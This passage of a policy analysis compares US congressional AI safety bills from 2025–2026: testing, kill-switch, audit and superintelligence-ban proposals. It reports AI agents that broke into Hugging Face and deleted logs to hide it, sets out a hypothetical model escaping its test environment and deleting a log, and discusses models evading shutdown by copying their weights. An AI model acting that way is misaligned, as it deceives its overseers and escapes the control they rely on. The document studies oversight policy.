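The department would mainly collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This term covers weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It also covers loss-of-control scenarios and scheming behaviour, which can occur without anyone intending harm. The definition includes attempts at any of these.

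The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system does any of seven things. Several are clearly serious, such as when a system "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", changes its safety constraints without permission or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Others are very broad. For example, a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when a user asked for one meets the definition because it "behaves contrary to its instruction". The last item is a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity.

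The bill uses this broad definition to set what the department would study, and no fine depends on it. The definition would be a bad basis for fines, but for study it may be better to include too much than too little. The department would still have to separate the trivial cases from the dangerous ones, and the bill has no scale of severity like the one from Apollo Research.

The bill defines scheming behaviour as an AI system acting to deceive the people who designed or operate it. It gives two examples, "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Scheming makes the tests less reliable, since a model that hides what it can do may look safe to the testers. The agents that interfered with logs before the attack on Hugging Face would fit both this definition and the one for loss of control.

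"Artificial superintelligence" has three elements, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings.
- It can match or exceed human performance in most domains.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that at least equals people in most areas and has some potential to escape oversight by altering itself. Many other definitions require AI to surpass people at nearly everything. The bill asks the department to help Congress determine whether AI systems under human control could become superintelligent, escape that control or threaten humanity's existence, but it does not forbid superintelligence.

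### The plan for permanent oversight

The testing is meant to lead to a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI, which the Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days of enactment and then update at least once a year. If the department used all of its 90 days to set up the programme, the first version would draw on at most 270 days of testing.

The recommendation would have to cover standards, certification and licensing, so it could revive the licences proposed in the 2023 outline. It would also have to outline automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and address whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. A separate clause would require the programme to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". Congress could ignore all of this because the department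 would only be advising it.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes sense for an experiment, and would force a later Congress to decide whether the testing had been worth it. But the programme could lapse because Congress failed to agree on a permanent system.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bill want the government to have the same information as the companies. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley says the risks of AI are growing "unchecked and underreported". Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that if developers are right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about oversight.

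At the launch, the sponsors themselves talked about infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs, although a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* did mention loss of control. Even at the hearing a year later, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This is consistent with the bill, because someone who doubts the severe cases can still want tests that might show the doubts are justified.

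#### Cost and delay

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that compliance would take time and money that developers could otherwise spend on keeping America's lead over other countries. The direct cost is probably modest, because few companies train models above the threshold and those that do already have the materials on the list.

Delay is the more serious worry. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests and does not define what counts as taking part in the programme. If a developer has to wait for the results to count as having taken part, a slow department could hold up a release for months without ever deciding to. The bill also contains no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, which makes delay more likely. A deadline for each test and a budget for testers would answer most of this objection without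 weakening the bill.

#### Whether testing amounts to approval

Reason quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This misdescribes the text, because the Secretary cannot refuse a release over test results. Chemical Facility Security News makes a more careful criticism. It accepts that the department would get no formal power to regulate, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice and would certainly grow into active regulation.

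Any licensing system would need another act of Congress, so "certain" is too strong. But the growth is at least partly intended. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable post giving its author's personal views, lists the precedent for imposing costs on AI development among the bill's merits. Supporters and opponents seem to agree on where the bill could lead, but not on whether that would be good.

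#### Why the Energy Department

Biometric Update notes that the Energy Department, which would run the tests, has some of the world's most capable supercomputers and long experience of national security research, both of which are useful for classified tests of very large models. The publication also expects industry and civil-liberties groups to ask why an energy agency should decide whether a product can go on the market.

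In September 2026, Senate negotiators working on a different proposal preferred the Commerce Department, which already has its own AI safety researchers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Either department would need people who can test for deception, and Commerce is closer to having them.

The government would hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable files. A thief who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it. The bill makes testing classified but has no rules on how the department must store what developers send it. That omission seems more important than which department runs the programme.

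#### A threshold that ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could eventually stay below 10²⁶ operations. Computing also gets cheaper, so ordinary models could end up above that threshold. The sponsors anticipated this and let the Secretary propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law.

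The numerical threshold has the advantage that a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it, while nobody can be sure in advance what the model will be able to do. A better rule might let the Secretary lower the threshold quickly unless Congress objected, but that would give the executive more power, which the sponsors apparently wanted to avoid.

#### What the bill would miss

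Some supporters of testing think the bill's oversight should begin earlier and last longer. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, says testing before release is important but not enough, and wants reports of what goes wrong afterwards. S. 2938 defines an adverse incident at length but does not require companies to report one.

MIRI would like companies to disclose information before training a model and before using it internally, because a superintelligent system would be dangerous even if nobody outside the company had access to it. MIRI also asks for the permanent plan to cover how the United States could be sure that other countries were preventing or managing superintelligence too.

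The bill's bar on deployment would not have applied in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was using its agents internally and had not deployed them in the bill's sense. If the Energy Department had already tested the same models, it might have found that they cheat and hide the evidence, and might have warned OpenAI, but it could not have stopped the test. The bill would probably have helped the government understand the incident better without preventing it.

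### The bill's status in December 2026

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day its sponsors introduced it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became its second cosponsor, after Blumenthal, on 19 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. She was the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members, according to *S. 2938*, a page on another tracker, LegisLetter. Her influence might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

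After the Hugging Face incident, the sponsors tried to bypass the committee by writing to congressional leaders in mid-September to ask for a vote. They argued that the rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill seems to have had no markup or vote by early December.

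Hawley had meanwhile put more of his effort into making companies liable for harm. The day after he introduced the testing bill, he joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in introducing the AI LEAD Act. The act would treat AI systems as products so that people they harm could sue, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Developers would be liable for harm, including emotional distress, caused by their failure to take reasonable care. In October 2026 Hawley followed the act with a bill on hacking by AI agents.

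Other proposals have also drawn some attention away from S. 2938. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, surveys what the next Congress might take up. Its section on frontier-model safety describes several bills from 2026 but not S. 2938. Cruz said that month that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. His comment suggests that he did not expect his committee to act before then. If the sponsors reintroduce S. 2938 in January, Blumenthal will be in the majority and Hawley in the minority.

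## The bills of 2026: shutdown powers, audits and a ban on superintelligence

S. 2938 would let federal officials study a dangerous model but not stop it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to go further, from a compulsory off switch to a ban on building superintelligence. Two House bills, both introduced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, set out in full the duties they would impose. Many of the other proposals were still summaries, press releases or unpublished drafts that autumn, so it is much harder to tell what they would do.

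### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill's text carries a drafting date of 13 July, before either company had disclosed the incident, though a news story on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's announcement. The sponsors seem to have had a draft ready and then used the incident to argue for it.

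The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A laboratory that builds a very powerful model but sells nothing would not be covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

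Each covered company would have to be able to:

- stop a model from producing output;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that looks risky;
- shut the system down.

It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

#### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident: unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; concealment by the system of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a loss-of-control scenario. The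 bill defines the last as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text differs in two ways. Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, so a model that hid its actions from a monitoring system could be enough to trigger the power. The incident must also have already happened. Officials could not use the power against a model that had not yet misbehaved, even if they had good evidence that it was about to do something terrible.

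An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and might only require the company to suspend some accounts. The company would have to carry out the order, warn its users, and preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system generates as it runs). The department would then check compliance through an audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

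Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The deterrent would depend on the department's willingness to impose these maximums.

The bill would give investigators subpoena power, which no one had when OpenAI chose its own reviewers. However, the duty to preserve evidence starts only when the Secretary issues an order. A company could have up to 15 days to report an incident, and the bill would not require it to keep its logs before it reports, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes preservation as part of incident reporting. Starting the duty when the company learns of the incident would easily fix this.

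### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act deals mainly with what happens before an emergency. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists two more sponsors from each party. The July bill covers only frontier models, but in June the two had published a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that draft ran to 269 pages and would have frozen state AI laws for three years.

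The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the heaviest duties on the biggest companies, as measured by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
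| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

#### Audits and licensed assessors

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Because that framework could be weak, the largest developers would also need an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. These assessors would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. They would also assess models that a company uses only internally, which S. 2938 largely leaves out.

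A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors, write minimum requirements for the frameworks and receive the incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) defends this arrangement, arguing that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and an incentive to compete. But developers would choose and pay their assessors, who might compete by being lenient. The bill's main protection is that the under secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned about the problem. Victims of a disaster could almost never sue the assessor.

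The standard is odd because it counts precautions as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an assessor accepts that a model will bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the model passes, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale, whatever the benefits. The developer will also usually have the most optimistic estimate of those benefits.

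If an assessor finds a serious weakness, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The bill fines developers for not replying but does not directly fine them for failing to fix the problem, although later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix such weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

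The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered. It also notes that the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would make the FRONTIER Act even less able than S. 2938 to catch dangerous models that need less computing power.

#### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a violent or financial crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer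 or user.

Unlike Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act, Commerce would not have to wait for an incident, but would have to expect far greater harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack without human oversight, but it caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so Commerce could have acted only if it thought the agents might soon cause much more.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. No court could review an order until it was final, unless the company brought a constitutional claim. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison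 for up to ten years.

Under one clause of the FRONTIER Act, the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu noted that the Commerce Department had already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. An administration that wanted to do this on grounds of imminent catastrophe would have to make written findings, notify Congress and eventually go before a judge. The clause would also interfere with the Kill Switch Act if both became law, because it would override any other legal authority for such restrictions that does not expressly refer to the clause.

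#### The effect on state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is aimed at. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on negligence, and protect children from AI products. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

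The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. That is a fair point for companies that would otherwise write several versions of the same report. But replacing state duties with federal ones is less attractive if the new federal office is as weak as its critics expect, because the state duties would disappear even if federal officials enforced the new ones badly.

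### Senate bills and drafts

In July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its stated purpose is to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Its main requirement, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, is that developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A company that did not would be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, thinks the access requirement may be the central proposal in a wider package of Warner's bills.

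Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes the bill as the latest sign of support for stronger federal oversight. The bill's title is not good evidence that it deals with loss of control, because the same title could fit a bill on misuse or ordinary software security.

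The most important Senate talks involved the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill could appear as early as the following week. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and the public details came largely from unnamed people close to the negotiations.

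According to Reuters, the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care". Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also debating an override of some state laws and a power to block the release of unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. It was unclear what "reasonable" would mean. In older industries, courts can compare a company with its careful competitors, but that does not help much if no developer has a good method for controlling its most capable systems.

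The talks may not have been about loss of control. The Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times describes Klobuchar's proposal as aimed at nuclear and biological threats enabled by AI, which would normally mean people misusing AI, though Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the greatest risks from AI models. A bill limited to weapons could still send government testers into the companies, but it would not require them to look for deception or resistance to shutdown.

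On 16 September a group of organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for more in a letter published by ARI (2026). They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. They also called for independent tests before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further.

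Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that was closer to those demands. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework covers loss of human control and autonomous agents that escape secure test environments. Developers would have to pass independent audits before releasing a covered model, and would have to report serious incidents. The framework was a list of proposals, not a bill, but Cantwell could chair the committee again from January.

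Hawley's bill on hacking by AI agents followed later in October. In early December, AP reported that several more bills and discussion drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in the Capitol. The leading ideas included kill switches and continuous independent testing, but there was no clear agreement on which ideas would make it into a final law.

### Standards for AI agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder than its name suggests. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 3 September that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, were introducing the bill that day. They announced it themselves on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it as not formally introduced.

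*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, describes guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, on how organisations can keep a list of every agent on their systems, verify who built and runs each one, and monitor what the agents do. The announcement presents the guidance as standards and best practices and mentions no duty to follow them. Good guidance could still help, because a company that doesn't know which agents are running on its network has little chance of stopping the right one. A court might also later treat the standards as evidence of what a careful company should have done.

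### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. At the time, they released a summary but not the bill's text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke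 the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

A system would count as superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

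In March, Sanders and the New York Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a less direct measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its findings begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe, but it does not require developers to keep their systems under control.

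### How the proposals compare

The dates in the last column show how recent the information is. "Unclear" means that public descriptions of the proposal did not settle the point.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Systems covered | Loss of control named? | Duty on developers | Enforcing body | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley, Blackburn (R); Blumenthal (D) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Yes | Take part in federal tests | Energy Department | None apparent | In committee, December 2026 |
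| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D); Moran (R) | Over $100 million in computing; company earns $500 million a year from such systems | Yes, defined | Keep an off switch; report incidents | Homeland Security, through CISA | Overrides public-records laws only | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Yes, not defined | Audits, assessments, incident reports | Commerce; attorneys general | Blocks state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | In House committees, September 2026 |
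| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061 | Warner (D) | Frontier models | Unclear | Register models; give the NSA access before release | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim (D) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced before the November election |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D); Lawler (R) | AI agents | Rogue agents, in the title | None announced | None; NIST writes guidance | Unclear | Announced; not introduced by mid-September 2026 |
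| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I); Casar (D) | Superintelligence; the pause covers advanced AI | In substance | Do not build or deploy | New federal agency | Unclear | Summary released September 2026 |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune draft | Klobuchar (D); Cruz, Thune (R) | Unclear | Unclear | Take reasonable precautions | Commerce; courts | Would block some state laws | Talks stalled, late September 2026 |
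| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Yes | Audits before release; incident reports | Unclear | Unclear | Published 7 October 2026; not a bill |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology.

### An escape during internal testing

Suppose a very large developer has trained a new model using more than 10²⁶ operations but has not released it. During an internal test of its coding skills, the model gets out of the test environment, opens files on other servers at the company without permission and deletes part of a log. An engineer discovers this on Monday at 9 a.m. Nobody outside the company has been harmed.

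The FRONTIER Act would apply immediately. It treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not the company has released the model. If the engineer's findings make such an incident reasonably likely, the company must report it by Thursday at 9 a.m. The company might argue that it never really lost control because the engineer stopped the model quickly, and the bill doesn't define the term. The deleted log could count as deception, which is also reportable, but only if it shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The under secretary could order an extra assessment. Commerce could stop the testing only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and the opened files and deleted log would probably not be enough.

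Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would argue that the model was being tested, because the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill requires red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's flaws, to take place in a controlled environment, which this model had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company might not have to report the incident and the Secretary might have no power to issue an order. OpenAI could have made the same argument about the incident that the sponsors cite to support their bill. Congress could settle the matter by adding that the exception ends when a system leaves its test environment.

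If the same model did the same thing a month later while helping the company's staff with ordinary work, the Kill Switch Act would clearly apply, even though the public still had no access to the model.

Other proposals would apply at different stages of the model's development. Under S. 2938 the Energy Department could already have asked for the weights, but the company would not have to report the escape. Under Warner's S. 5061 the NSA would receive the model at least three weeks before release, which would be after this escape but perhaps in time to discover that it could happen again. A Senate power to block releases would also apply only when the company tried to sell the model. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would monitor the model from the start, and the pause might have prevented the company from training it. Cantwell's framework describes almost exactly this kind of escape,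 but it is not yet a bill.

### Would a kill switch work?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies that other people run. In an article reproduced by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect such open-weight models and calls them "a difficult problem". He leaves open the possibility of including them in an alert system later, which might show officials where the danger was but would not recall the copies.

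A model that had copied its own weights to somebody else's computers would raise the same difficulty. In the most serious cases, the switch could fail because of the same ability that made someone want to use it. The bill allows for this possibility by treating interference with a shutdown as an incident, but it does not expressly require companies to test their switches, and CISA's shutdown standards would be voluntary. Regular drills, with the model running and the switch on separate hardware, seem worth adding.

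Even a perfect off switch is also useless until someone notices that something is wrong. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. Shutdown powers therefore depend on monitoring and incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act is stronger on both.

Shutting a system down can also cause harm, for example if hospitals or power companies depend on it. The Kill Switch Act deals with this fairly well. It directs the Secretary to consider slower or partial measures, such as limiting a model's speed or moving users to an earlier version, and to take account of critical infrastructure.

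The political objection to restrictions is that the United States would lose its lead. The administration has argued this about heavy regulation in general, though Trump had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, according to the Wall Street Journal article. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that people will trust and use a technology more if they can stop it. A switch would probably cost companies little directly, because those that sell access to a model over the internet can already cut it off. They have more reason to worry about who can order them to do so. A Secretary who disliked a company could suspend its main product over a minor incident, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. The proportionality requirement and the report to Congress offer some protection, but a faster court hearing would offer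 more.

### Could a ban work?

The proposed definition of superintelligence is a serious problem. AP describes current frontier models as expertly solving complex problems on their own, and a prosecutor could argue that some already match people across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' announcement refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", but their summary also includes systems that only match it. Developers need to know which standard applies, because they could face 20 years in prison. Casar's description, "AI systems too powerful to control", is closer to the actual danger, but nobody has a reliable test for that either.

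The sponsors compare their penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Enforcement might be more practical than it sounds, because training a frontier model currently takes large numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could look for both, at least while training needs that much computing.

Critics also ask what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. The sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements and export controls so that nobody else builds superintelligence. In support of the earlier data-centre bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), but both made this conditional on other countries doing the same. The Sanders-Casar ban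 would apply in the United States before any such international agreement existed.

Supporters answer that it makes no sense to race towards something that nobody can control. In comments to AP, Stuart Russell compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. If he is right about the danger, the ban is justified even if China continues, though it would then only partly protect Americans. People who think developers will probably learn to control such systems will see the ban as giving up a lot for little benefit.

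Sanders and Casar also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. But the ban on superintelligence goes further than those conditional promises, because it is permanent and the summary describes no way to lift it if researchers solve the control problem.

The pause has a different weakness. It ends only when the new agency has its rules in place, so a president could prolong it by leaving the agency without staff or end it quickly by approving very weak rules.

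## Why no such bill has become law

By early December 2026 neither chamber had passed any of these bills. Gridlock only partly explains this, because the same Congress had just passed a large and contested bill on permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate approved it in November by 62 votes to 33 and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, all supported the permit bill, while no bill on loss of control had similar backing.

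### Committees and party leaders

As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz did not have to hold a markup on S. 2938, and he was negotiating a different bill with Klobuchar and Thune. His view of the risk was unclear. In September he told a television audience, "This is scary stuff," but Hindustan Times reports that he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

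Responsibility for AI is also split among congressional committees, since the subject touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. A bill that falls under several committees can stall in any of them. Congress tried to avoid this problem by using working groups, which produced road maps and basic proposals but no law.

In the House, where the majority's leaders control floor time, Johnson opposed emergency action and wanted Congress to meet with the heads of the AI companies. He disagreed with Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who had called for a special session on AI. House leaders also gave other legislation priority. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump had said he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. House Republicans arranged to attach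 the act to the annual defence bill.

### Sixty votes and a short calendar

The Senate requires 60 votes to end debate, which can stop even a bill that Congress passes every year. On 14 July a motion to take up the defence bill failed even though senators voted 50 to 46 in favour, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats were objecting to the bill's cost and to Trump's military action against Iran. Republicans began this Congress with 53 of the 100 seats, so an AI safety bill backed by every Democrat would still have needed 13 Republican votes.

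Congress also had little time. Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, shortly before the summer recess. When the House came back on 14 September, it had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Two weeks later, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

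A short calendar doesn't adequately explain why S. 2938 has not become law, because its sponsors had introduced it a year earlier. It is a better explanation for the bills that followed the Hugging Face incident.

### Divisions within both parties

Neither party had a single position. Among Republicans, Hawley wanted compulsory testing and liability, while Johnson warned against haste. Some Democrats supported Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and others wanted only tougher safety reviews or compulsory reporting. A majority in favour of acting therefore did not give any particular bill a majority. According to AP, lawmakers in early December had not even agreed whether a federal law should override state laws.

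AI companies added to the confusion by giving lawmakers different answers about which rules they could accept. OpenAI and others publicly welcomed oversight but at times privately warned against rules they considered too burdensome, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic often asked for stricter rules than the rest of the industry.

### The race with China

In a television interview on 13 September, Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He called that a threat to every American.

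The stronger argument behind the slogan is that American rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers went on training models. If the American lead is only months, one slow review could erase it. China might then build the most capable systems, and the United States would lose military and economic power and much of its influence over how anyone manages the danger. Even someone very worried about losing control of AI might therefore want to protect the lead, because the country in front is in a better position to slow down later. Congress also rarely repeals a law once companies and agencies have organised around it, so a mistake made in a panic could last for decades.

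Those who want faster action reply that being ahead does not help a country that cannot control what it has built. According to The Straits Times, Lieu told CNN that if people cannot turn off agents that go rogue, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse. Those who want faster action can also fairly say that Congress already had proposals to work from. Russell had called for a kill switch in 2023, and senators had had the text of S. 2938 for almost a year when Johnson spoke.

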